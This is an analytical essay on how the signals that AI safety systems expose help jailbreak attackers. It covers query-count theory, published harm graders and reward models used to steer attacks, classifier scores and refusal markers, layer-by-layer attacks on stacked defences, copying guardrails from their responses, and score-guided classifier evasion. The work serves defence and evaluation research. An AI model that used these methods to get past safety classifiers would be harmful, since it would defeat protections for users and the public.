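Two of the attacks, PAIR and GCG, were adaptive, meaning they used each result to choose the next attempt. GCG is an older method that tries to make compliant wording more likely. For comparison, a non-adaptive attack kept rewording the request. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. To estimate I(Z;T), the researchers trained a small language model to link the visible signals to success.

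Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when they could see only the answer. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. On a log-log plot of queries against estimated leakage, the adaptive attacks fell close to a straight line, with a slope between −1.03 and −0.97 for every model. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The slopes for the rewording attack ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as expected for an attack that doesn't use the extra signals.

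Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1. Their results include one exception, a fit for DeepSeek-R1 with a p-value of 0.039, but among some twenty fits, chance would produce about one like it. The pattern also held when they made the models' choice of words less random, which reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries. They describe the rise as exponential, although under their law halving the leakage only doubles the queries.

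### Where the proof goes wrong

A simple case contradicts the claimed minimum. Suppose a product is equally likely to use either of two classifiers, and its answer always reveals which one. The answer carries 1 bit, and one query identifies the classifier with no chance of error. But for a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of 6.64/1 queries, which rounds up to seven.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess. An attacker who guesses a yes-or-no fact wrongly at most 1% of the time can have at most H(0.01), or 0.08 bits, of uncertainty left. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that this remainder is smaller than log2(1/ε). They then treat log2(1/ε) as the amount of information the attacker must have gathered, which doesn't follow. The attacker has to gather only the difference between the uncertainty at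 the start and the uncertainty at the end:

N ≥ (H(T) − H(ε)) / I(Z;T)

For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the numerator is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, so the minimum is 92 queries at 0.01 bits per query instead of 664, and two queries at 0.51 bits per query instead of 13. The numerator never exceeds 1, however small ε becomes, because a yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit of information.

This corrected minimum may be lower than any attacker can reach, so we also calculate the number of queries for a noisy case directly. An answer that is right 55.9% of the time carries about 0.01 bits. If the attacker keeps asking until "yes" leads "no" by 20, or the reverse, the leading answer is right more than 99% of the time, after about 167 queries on average. An attacker who has to fix the number of queries in advance needs roughly 380. Both figures are well below 664, so the claimed minimum is wrong for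 weak signals too.

Most of the gap comes from another error, in the argument that an attacker can reach the minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin confuse mutual information with a different measure of how easily an attacker can tell two signals apart. For weak signals, that measure is about four times as large as mutual information, and 167 is about a quarter of 664.

When an attacker uses many weak, noisy and independent answers to work out one fixed fact, the number of queries needed is proportional to log(1/ε)/I, where ε is the acceptable probability of error and I is the information each answer leaks. Halving the leakage doubles the number of queries, while becoming much more certain adds comparatively few. The constant of proportionality depends on how the attacker may ask. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) compared testers who fix everything in advance,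 testers who can stop early, and testers who can also choose each question based on earlier answers. The number of queries needed grew logarithmically with the penalty for error in every case, but at different rates.

Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, give a more general theory that also explains why the noiseless case is so cheap. They build on a result by Marat Burnashev in which the number of possibilities and the tolerated error contribute separately to the cost. In simplified form:

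N ≈ log2(M)/C + log2(1/ε)/D

M is the number of possibilities, and C is the number of bits the attacker gains per query while narrowing them down. D measures how well the best available question can confirm or rule out the leading candidate. If some question has a noiseless answer, D is infinite and the attacker needs no extra queries to be certain. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula leaves out the first term, which is larger when the secret is long and the answers are reliable.

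Their formula is more reliable for long secrets, such as a product's hidden instructions, because they use Fano's inequality correctly in a separate derivation for secrets with many possible values. At a 1% chance of failure, a secret with more than about 210 equally likely values requires at least log2(1/ε) bits, so their formula gives a valid, if low, minimum. This minimum holds only if each answer carries at most I bits given the earlier ones. An adaptive attacker can break this condition, because early answers may show where to ask. In the five-band example, changing a single bit was a reliable test only once the attacker had found the edge.

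### Searching for an input that works

A deeper problem with applying the law to jailbreaks is that an attacker isn't trying to work out a fixed yes-or-no fact. A thief who tries a combination knows for certain whether it opened the lock, but may still have thousands left to try. Similarly, an attacker may be sure that the last reply was a failure, and even that some jailbreak exists, without having found one. In Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, ε is the chance of guessing T wrongly, whereas in their experiments it is the chance of still having no success after N queries.

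If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who ignores every reply needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. Reducing the chance of failure, ε, from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of attempts, to 917. The number therefore grows with log(1/ε) even when the attacker learns nothing from the replies. Kaneko and Baldwin instead say that an attacker needs about 1/ε queries when almost nothing leaks. For ε = 0.01 that is 100 queries, fewer than the 664 their formula gives when there is some leakage, although extra information can't make an attacker's task harder.

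Finding an input that works can also be easier than finding a secret, because many inputs may work and the attacker needs only one. If one candidate in a hundred works, finding a working one takes about log2(100) = 6.6 bits of guidance, compared with about 20 bits for a unique string among a million. An answer is useful if it helps the attacker tell promising inputs from hopeless ones, and whether the last attempt succeeded is only part of that information.

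The estimates of leakage in the jailbreak tests are therefore hard to interpret. Kaneko and Baldwin define success by the model's reply alone, which the attacker could see in all four settings. Since the reply already determines success, logits can't add information about it. The extra half bit they report must have another source. Successes may have been more frequent, or the small model that estimated the leakage may have extracted more information from numbers than from text. The slopes near −1 show that the estimates predicted well how many queries these attacks needed, but they don't confirm the theorem.

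The drop from a thousand queries to a hundred is more believable because it has a simple explanation. GCG is guided by how likely the target model is to comply, which it can get directly from logits but must otherwise estimate by sampling replies. An attack guided by something else might gain much less from logits. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, for example, the likelihood of a compliant opening was a far worse guide than a harm score based on the whole reply.

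It is also unclear how much harm the successful jailbreaks would have done. Kaneko and Baldwin counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply in any harmful category. Such a classifier can flag an abusive reply that doesn't help the attacker, or miss a useful one written in neutral language. The query counts therefore measure the number of queries needed to get a flagged reply, and getting dangerous help may take more or fewer.

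None of the four settings gave the attacker a safety classifier's score, so the experiment doesn't measure what such a score would add. A private judge reveals nothing new about the target model, because it reads only the reply, which the attacker already has. It can still save the attacker many queries by turning a long text into a ranking that a program can act on. Mutual information doesn't capture this benefit, because it counts everything that an attacker with unlimited skill could extract from a reply, and real attackers may need a judge to extract even a small part of it.

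## What publishing a grader or reward model gives attackers and defenders

An attacker who needs a program to rank replies by harm can usually download one. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and Google's later ShieldGemma models range from 2 to 27 billion. Meta released Llama Guard 4 in 2025. The HarmBench classifier has 13 billion parameters, and the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion. StrongREJECT is public as a fine-tuned scorer and as a written rubric that anyone can give to a chat model as instructions.

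Releases in 2026 include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and the open model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which checks replies in several languages. Its developers call it a "constitutional" guard, after Anthropic's name for its own classifiers. Some graders are now small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. GLiGuard, one of several that *Opir* (2026) surveys, has only 300 million parameters.

Publishing a judge's weights (the model's parameters) gives an attacker more than publishing its rubric. An attacker with only the rubric can have any capable model apply it, but the grades will differ somewhat from the original judge's. An attacker with the weights can run the original judge and see more than its final answer. The HarmBench classifier, for example, computes a probability for each answer before giving its verdict, and anyone who runs it can read those probabilities. The attacker can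 also compute gradients, which show how small changes to the text would change the probabilities.

### Published graders inside attacks

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) used the HarmBench classifier's probability as the main reward for an attacking model that keeps learning during each attack. A yes-or-no verdict would have taught the model almost nothing on hard requests. With 120 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 72.4% of requests across four target models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The same attacker averaged 55.9% when it made 120 attempts without learning from the scores. On Llama-3-8B, the attacker that didn't learn needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the one that did.

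When the researchers removed the classifier from the reward, success on Llama-3-8B fell from 66% to 46%, about what the attacker achieved without learning (49%). But removing or changing several other parts of the method lowered success by a similar amount, and the researchers didn't try replacing the classifier with another grader. The test therefore shows that this attack needs a good score, but it might not have to come from HarmBench. The same classifier also helped decide which attacks had succeeded, which could favour an attacker trained on it. Hu and colleagues regraded some of the results with a Gemini model, and the learning attacker still did better.

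The budget of 120 queries doesn't include those used for grading. Part of the reward came from StrongREJECT's rubric, which the target model itself applied. In an attack on a hosted product, these grading requests would also pass through the company's servers. A stream of harmful texts with requests to rate them might be easier to notice than the attacks themselves.

Attackers can also use published graders to train a faster one, a process called distillation. Wu and colleagues trained a grader with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate three larger models. One was gpt-oss-safeguard, and the other two were general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. A search that used the small grader took 82 seconds per request, against 74 seconds for the same search with random numbers as scores, so grading took only about a tenth of the time. Each larger model first had to score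 29,744 replies that the team had collected from jailbreak attempts, nearly 90,000 scores in total, but all three models can run on an attacker's own machines.

Publishing a classifier's weights also makes the classifier easier to get past. If a company uses an open classifier as its filter, attackers can practise on an exact copy. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed search methods against a numeric score. These methods got past gpt-oss-safeguard on up to 80% of 40 harmful requests held back for testing, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. The score came from the classifier's internal probabilities, so this kind of search requires the weights. An attacker who gets past a filter must still make the target model comply, so the 80% doesn't measure how often attackers would get harmful help.

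### Reading a reward model in reverse

Researchers have published reward models as well as safety classifiers. An attacker could look for cases where a reward model mistakenly scores a harmful reply above a refusal, because a model trained on those scores has probably learned the same preference. The attacker can learn more from these mistakes than from reversing the sign of the scores and searching for the replies that score worst. A reward model built partly for safety gives harmful replies low scores, but reward models also give low scores to nonsense and wrong answers, so the reversed score would be a poor measure of harm.

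Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, proposed such mistakes as a general explanation of jailbreaks. They also showed that an attacker can find the mistakes without the reward model, because comparing a safety-trained model with its base model reveals much the same information.

The reasoning starts from a common form of training, in which a model earns a reward for good replies and pays a penalty for straying from the base model. The best possible result of this training has a known formula:

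π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request and y is a reply. The base model gives that reply with probability π₀(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y|x). The reward is r, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when we compare two replies. Xie and colleagues leave out β, which only sets the scale, and define the gap between a harmless reply y⁺ and a harmful reply y⁻ as

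gap = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

The gap is positive if training favoured the harmless reply over the harmful one. Suppose training raises the chance of a certain refusal from 10% to 80% and cuts the chance of a certain harmful reply from 20% to 1%. With natural logarithms, the gap is log 8 − log 0.05, or about 5.1. For an unusual wording of the same request, training might raise the chance of the refusal from 10% to 12% and that of the harmful reply from 20% to 30%. The gap is then log 1.2 − log 1.5, or about −0.2, which means training favoured the harmful reply for this wording.

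A developer who releases both a base model and its safety-trained version has therefore published something close to a reward model. The match is approximate because the formula assumes that training reached the best possible result, and real safety training has several stages. The difference between the two models measures what training did, which may differ from the scores the developer's own reward model would give.

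Xie and colleagues tested the gap on five models, each with its own planted trigger phrase that unlocks harmful replies. The gap was negative for about 20% of requests without a trigger, about 40% with another model's trigger, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test used harmful replies that the model had written in response to its own trigger, and these were bound to be likely when the trigger was present.

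With ten attempts per request, attacks guided by the gap succeeded on 94% to 100% of test requests against three open models but on only 10.6% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. To use the gap directly, an attacker needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to particular replies, which a hosted product can withhold. But Xie and colleagues report that attacks they developed on open models often worked on GPT-4o too.

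In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft used the same harm score to train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. If the target's reply gets a harm score of A, between 0 and 1, the attacker's reward includes A and the defender's reward is 1 − A. The researchers also cite earlier work in which rewarding models for harmful replies quickly undid their safety training.

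### The argument against release

The argument for keeping graders private has four steps:

1. An automated search needs something to score its attempts.
2. Published graders score them well.
3. The alternatives are worse or more expensive.
4. Publishing a grader therefore makes attacks easier.

Searches can succeed without a score, but they work much better with one. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker models succeeded on 60% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 before training on scores and 91% after. A version of the same model with its safety training undone, but no training on attack scores, succeeded on only 55%, so the untrained attacker was evidently limited more by lack of skill than by reluctance to attack.

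Published graders are also fairly accurate on ordinary results. In Wu and colleagues' human check, the HarmBench classifier agreed with one reader on 94.5% of replies and with the other on 91.5%, while the two readers agreed with each other on 95%. But those replies came from a search guided by a different grader. A search guided by the HarmBench classifier would probably have found more of its mistakes.

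The claim that the alternatives are worse or more expensive is the weakest part of the argument. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their training scores from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose chat model, and a few simple automatic checks, and used the HarmBench classifier only to measure the results. Their smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, still raised its success rate from 37% to 84.5%. The larger one succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench requests against three models it had never trained on. General-purpose models also supplied two of the three sets of scores behind Wu and colleagues' grader, which would probably have worked nearly as well without the safety classifier.

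The small chat models that Gao tested missed many harmful replies, so an attacker with little hardware may still depend on a specialized classifier.

Large hosted models grade better, but they cost money and their providers can suspend accounts, as OpenAI did when Limbach and colleagues tested attacks on a hosted model. It is less clear how providers treat people who only submit harmful text for grading. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, but a provider may be more tolerant of Microsoft's researchers than of a stranger. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) left out hosted commercial models partly because their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

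An attacker can avoid these obstacles by downloading a capable general-purpose model instead. Running one with around 27 billion parameters takes a good graphics card, and distillation can then make the grading fast. The claim about alternatives therefore applies mainly to attackers who lack the hardware or skill to do this.

How much publishing a grader helps attackers also depends on what is already public. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard can't be withdrawn, so a new grader helps attackers only to the extent that it is better or faster than these. Publishing a typical research judge in late 2026 probably doesn't help them much.

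The argument is much stronger for a classifier that guards a live product. A general harm judge can't show exactly where that classifier's decision boundary lies, so attackers' alternatives to it are worse. Publishing the weights would also allow the kind of search in *Claudini*.

### What defenders gain from release

Researchers need a common judge to compare their results. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates in earlier papers on jailbreaks, partly because the papers define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others require the reply to achieve the harmful goal. A public judge lets one team regrade another's attack. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to grade SEMA, a rival method, and their own best attacker on the same HarmBench requests. SEMA succeeded on 84.5% of them and their attacker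 on 91%.

Outsiders can also check a public grader. Because Limbach and colleagues could run AEGIS themselves, they discovered that it counts empty replies as successful attacks. Published rules allow outside checks too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, lists the probing of moderation boundaries among its possible misuses, but still favours releasing the rules behind its labels so that other people can audit them.

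Defenders can also train on the same signal as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the defender. They also rewarded it for helpful answers to harmless requests, because a model rewarded only for avoiding harm can learn to refuse everything. The table shows how the defender changed after training against the larger attacker.

| Test | Before training | After training |
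|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: attacks that succeed | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak: attacks that succeed | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| DAN: attacks that succeed | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest: attacks that succeed | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| MMLU: general knowledge | 73.5% | 73.3% |

The defender kept its general knowledge, but it refused about ten percentage points more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which resemble harmful ones. It also remained fairly weak against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks unlike those it had trained against. The attacker had settled on a few styles of attack, so the defender trained against only those. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies.

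Training against a stronger attacker produced a stronger defender, because a defender that easily blocks weak attacks learns little from them. HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against the defender trained with the smaller attacker, compared with 4.7% for the one trained with the larger attacker. In another comparison, averaged over three runs, the rate was 7.1% when the attacker started without any practice and 4.9% when it had practised first.

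This is good evidence that a harm score can improve a defence, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to publish a grader to do so. The score came from GPT-4.1, so defenders can use general-purpose models in training just as attackers can. Defenders do need public graders to compare and check results, because different teams have to use or inspect the same judge. Attackers can use any sufficiently good judge, so keeping a research judge private may hurt defenders more than attackers.

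### Benchmarks that keep their judge private

MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks, has kept the judge for its main safety benchmark private. The judge combines several models, and *AILuminate* (2025) explains that MLCommons withholds their identities, the data used to fine-tune them and the rule for combining their answers. The secrecy is meant to prevent gaming by the companies being tested, rather than to stop attackers. A company with a copy of the judge could use it as a filter, block every reply it would flag, and get a perfect score, while its product still released every harmful reply that the judge misses.

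Maple and colleagues' jailbreak benchmark, also from MLCommons, is somewhat more open. They publish the rubric, the rules for deciding what counts as a violation, and the judge's error rates. They withhold the judge's component models, instructions and thresholds, except for authorized review. These details would help an attacker, and Maple and colleagues argue that developers could also use them to tune models to score well with the judge instead of meeting the safety standard.

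The published rubric is still useful to attackers. The official judge returns only a verdict, but an attacker can get a graded score by having a chat model apply the rubric, which rates each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. The first AILuminate judge may also have resembled public classifiers, since MLCommons considered Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as starting points. An attacker could try public classifiers as surrogates for such a judge, hoping they share some of its mistakes.

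Secrecy makes the benchmark's results harder to check. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At these error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's replies, even if every reply had been safe. It actually flagged 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks. Its error rates in the benchmark must have been different, perhaps because the replies used to measure them were harder to grade, but outsiders can't check this without the judge or the replies.

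The same problem affects one of the benchmark's more surprising findings. The judge found fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests for three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have missed harmful replies that were disguised. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish these explanations. Outside researchers with access to the judge could test at least the last one.

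Secure hardware may allow outside tests without publishing the material. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) used it to test a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private AILuminate prompts. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides check before they upload anything. Only summary results leave the enclave. Either side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. The paper reports a computing overhead of under 5%.

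The enclave's owner can still break this protection by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran the enclave, so keeping the prompts secret from Google depended on the hardware makers not colluding with it.

The pilot protected test prompts, but a similar arrangement could let outsiders check a private judge. They would upload replies that people had already graded, and the enclave would report only how often the judge disagreed with those grades. The judge's owner would have to require large batches and limit the number of tests, because the error rate for a single reply reveals the judge's verdict on it.

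## What deployed safety classifiers reveal

Attackers usually can't download the classifier that protects a live product, but they can learn about it from the product's responses. Any difference between the responses to two blocked requests can help their search, even if the company didn't intend to reveal it. They try to lower the classifier's score while keeping the request just as harmful, whereas in a search guided by a judge, they try to raise the judge's harm score.

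Companies give the most detailed signals to developers, who build products on the companies' models and don't have to pass the signals on to their users. Keeping the signals from users protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can also open a developer account and may then reach the same classifier that guards other developers' products.

### Scores, categories and severity bands

A numeric score gives an outsider the most information, because it lets them rank any two texts, including two that the classifier would block. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that checks text and images for 13 kinds of harm, such as harassment and advice on breaking the law. For each kind, the service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. One score in OpenAI's example has 16 decimal places, so an attacker could see the effect of an edit long before it changed the flag.

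Many of those digits mean little as a measure of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) as 0.95 for sexual content, 0.75 for illegal advice and 0.64 for threatening harassment. But an attacker who only wants to get past this classifier can use its score even where it is wrong about harm, because the attacker is looking for the classifier's mistakes. None of the 13 categories is specific to biology, so the service doesn't reveal the scores of the classifiers that detect biology-related content in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI could return only the flags, but developers use the scores to decide which cases to send to human reviewers.

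Category names show whether two attempts failed for the same reason, but they don't rank the attempts. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developers whose request triggers one of the company's classifiers receive a category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic could easily leave these out, but honest developers would then be unable to follow some of its advice. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends retrying most refused requests on another Claude model, but changing the prompt for refusals in one particular category.

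Amazon's filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, can be even more specific, returning the exact word or pattern that triggered a block (AWS, *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, 2026). Developers can also send text to the filters without running an AI model, which would let an attacker work on the filter separately. However, each customer sets its own word lists and forbidden topics, so an attacker's account wouldn't reveal anyone else's.

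Bands give an ordering, but an attacker sees progress only when an edit moves the text across a boundary. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates the severity of a text from 0 to 7, or on a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, according to Microsoft's *harm categories*. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* lets the caller choose the scale, so an attacker who is the caller can choose the longer one. Microsoft could withdraw the longer scale, but the puzzle with the hidden string showed that even a few bands can be enough for a patient attacker. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* defines Bedrock's bands as levels of confidence, so "high" for hate means that the text is very likely hateful, not that it is extremely hateful. Confidence is more useful than severity to an attacker trying to get past a filter that blocks on confidence.

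According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Gemini on Google Cloud can rate the probability and severity of four categories of harm, and it returns each rating as both a number and a band. A user who compares the two can work out where each band begins. Google states that it rounds the numbers to one decimal place, but its sample responses show about eight decimal places. The adjustable filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and when off they neither return ratings nor block anything. Another setting returns ratings without blocking, but Google restricts it to some customers.

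| Service | What it returns | How finely |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | A flag and a score in each of 13 categories, plus an overall flag | Numbers from 0 to 1, with 16 or more decimal places |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity in four categories | Eight levels or four, as the caller chooses |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, with filters on | Probability and severity in four categories | Four bands, plus numbers with about eight decimal places |
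| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence for six kinds of content, and any forbidden word or topic found | Four bands |
| Anthropic's refusal signal | A category and a short explanation | No score |

The first four services in the table help developers enforce their own rules, and developers need some detail to do that. Anthropic's signal comes from classifiers that enforce Anthropic's rules against its customers, so Anthropic has less reason to show how close a request came to triggering them.

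### Signals in the refusal itself

A product without scores may still show which stage blocked a request. Anthropic's API attaches a special marker to a classifier's refusal, returns the model's own refusal as ordinary text, and returns an error code when a request fails the initial checks. Google Cloud uses separate fields for a blocked prompt and a blocked reply. Google's *Safety settings* describes another developer interface that reveals less. Its general code for a safety block covers both prompts and replies, although three more specific codes apply only to prompts. A provider can hide the stage by giving the same response at each one, but then developers can't easily tell a classifier's false alarm from the model's own decision.

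Even without a marker, the wording of a refusal can show whether it came from a classifier or the model. A classifier typically triggers a stock sentence, while a model writes a new refusal each time, and this variation gives an attacker's judge more to compare. Providers can standardize the stock sentences fairly easily, but to standardize the model's own refusals they would have to retrain the model or replace its text, and users would lose any explanation or safe alternative it offered.

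Response time is a weaker clue to the same thing. If a classifier blocks a request before the target model starts writing, the refusal may arrive sooner than one that follows a complete reply. Network delays blur the difference, but an attacker can average over many requests. Bedrock reports the filter's processing time separately, which avoids the network noise. A provider can drop such a field without any downside, but hiding the difference in response time means making some users wait longer or doing unnecessary computation.

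Many products stream replies, so users see the text as the model writes it. If a classifier interrupts a reply, the attacker keeps the text that has already appeared and can compare how far two attempts got. Anthropic's sample refusal contains a fragment of the reply, while Google Cloud's filter clears the content of a reply it blocks. The most reliable way to remove this signal is to hold back each reply until the classifier has checked all of it, but this makes every user wait.

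That leaves the refusal itself, which shows only that an attempt failed. A provider can't hide a refusal without giving the attacker some other answer, but it can make refusals more expensive. Anthropic charges for certain refusals that arrive before any output, and says it does so to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. According to its help pages, the charges cover biology and other categories that Anthropic chose because they had the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. An attacker probing the biology classifier therefore pays for each of these refusals, and few honest users are charged by mistake.

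### Attacking a layered defence one layer at a time

Revealing which layer blocked an attempt can weaken a layered defence. Companies use several layers, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail at another. Suppose a product has three layers and one candidate in 100 gets past each, independently of the others. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs a million random tries on average (100 × 100 × 100). If the attacker also sees which layer blocked each attempt, and can solve the layers separately and combine the solutions, about 300 tries are enough (100 + 100 + 100).

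*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works in practice. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, protected a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier for requests and another for replies. They set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, which they consider too strict for most products. They then tried to get answers to ClearHarm, a collection of dangerous requests with no innocent use, and counted an attempt as successful only if the reply got the maximum harm rating.

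The strongest existing attack tested never succeeded against the best pair of classifiers. A staged attack that targeted each layer of the defense separately succeeded on 71% of requests. The attacker received no scores and learned only whether each request got through and, if not, which layer had blocked it.

The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. The layers were not fully separable, because what got past the classifiers sometimes made the target model's reply less helpful. The best staged attack therefore succeeded less often than the existing attack did against the same model without classifiers, so the layers still gave some protection.

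McKenzie and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't see the blocking stage. They developed an attack on a substitute defence that they controlled, then used it on the real one, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This took 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 507 for the staged attack. It also needed to query the real system only 40 times per request, at the end, so monitoring would be less likely to notice the attack.

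McKenzie and colleagues describe the 33% as evidence that an attacker can prepare without any contact with the target. Their own test did involve contact, because they saved time by trying candidates on the target's individual classifiers to choose the most promising ones. An attacker without that access would have to try combinations on the whole system, which would take more queries. The comparison with 71% doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the stage, since the two attacks also differed in other ways, including how much computing they used. McKenzie and colleagues add that the transferred attack would fail against a classifier that checks a reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's classifiers now do.

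Both signals existed in real products at the time. Claude Opus 4's responses showed which component had blocked a request, and the researchers could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. They found weaknesses in both products by attacking the components separately. Both models are now several generations old, but Anthropic's current documentation still distinguishes a classifier's refusal from the model's own.

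McKenzie and colleagues make several recommendations to defenders:

- Make all refusals look alike, for example by having the target model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
- Run every stage even after one has flagged the request, so that the response time doesn't show where the block happened.
- Keep the classifiers private, and don't release close relatives of them as open models or moderation services.
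- Make the classifiers unlike anything an attacker could use as a substitute, by training them on private data or building them on an unpublished model.

The first two would make a staged attack harder, and the others are meant for transferred attacks, which are harder to prevent. Running every stage would probably add little compute, because blocked requests should be a small share of ordinary traffic. Identical refusals would be more disruptive, because Anthropic tells developers to check for its refusal marker and retry on another model, and they couldn't do this reliably if every refusal looked the same.

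### Copying a classifier from its responses

An attacker can also use a product's responses to train a surrogate, then search for attacks against it in private. Yao, Xia and colleagues trained a small open Llama model to imitate the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, spending less than $85 on queries (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, November 2025).

They report that the copies matched the originals' rules with a score above 0.92 out of 1 on a multiple-choice test of values covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics. Two systems can agree on such questions and still block different requests. The Llama model may also have agreed with many of the answers before any training.

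The copies did worse on actual jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's harm scores were 0.025 for ChatGPT and 0.201 for its copy, 0.114 and 0.277 for DeepSeek and its copy, and 0.054 and 0.294 for Qwen3 and its copy. When GPT-4o did the scoring, the gaps were smaller for DeepSeek and Qwen3 but larger for ChatGPT (0.170 against 0.375 for its copy). On prompt injections, however, GPT-4o rated the ChatGPT copy slightly safer than the original (0.470 against 0.528). So the copies learned some of the originals' safe behavior, but how much depends on the judge and the type of attack.

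The copies also distinguished attacks from harmless requests with 84% to 90% accuracy. But an attacker mainly needs to know how often the copy and the original block the same requests, especially near the boundary, and none of these figures measures that. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether attacks that work on a copy also work on the original. Their copies also imitate the combined effect of the target model's trained refusals and any separate classifier, so they may be a poor guide to the classifier's own boundary. The experiment is good evidence that imitating these products takes few resources, but it only weakly supports the idea that the copies would help an attacker.

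A classifier that returns numerical scores should be easier to copy, because each score shows how close a text came to the boundary. How long a copy stays useful depends on how often the provider changes the original. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that thresholds based on its scores may need adjusting. An attacker would also need to retrain a copy after these upgrades. Google doesn't update the adjustable filter of a Gemini version after release, so a copy would stay accurate for as long as that version was in use.

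### A search with 300 visible scores

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026) tested what an attacker can do by watching a classifier's score directly. The attacks add text to a harmful request so that a classifier clears it, while the request stays readable. Kanwat first trained a small open classifier, Shieldstral, to resist many of these attacks. Their success rate on new examples fell from 75% to about 1%, which would normally suggest the problem was solved.

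Kanwat then ran an automated search with access to the hardened classifier's score, allowing 300 calls for each of 50 harmful requests that the classifier had correctly flagged.

| Attack on the hardened classifier | Requests cleared, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One piece of ordinary harmless text, chosen before seeing any score | 3 |
| Search through known types of attack, without using scores | 4 |
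| Score-guided search, adding only ordinary harmless text | 26 |
| Full score-guided search | 47 |

The third row is the study's control, which had the same budget as the full search and also had access to the scores, but couldn't use the specially constructed text that the classifier had learned to resist. It still got 26 requests cleared, so about half of the weakness didn't depend on that text. Another version of the classifier, with unforgeable markers around the user's text, held up better against the full search but still cleared 34 requests.

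The gap between 47 and 4 may reflect both the score and a difference in the material the two searches used. Every successful attempt in the full search included text from a collection of ordinary user prompts that the search without scores didn't have. The score may still be extremely valuable, particularly as the search without it made almost 700 attempts per request.

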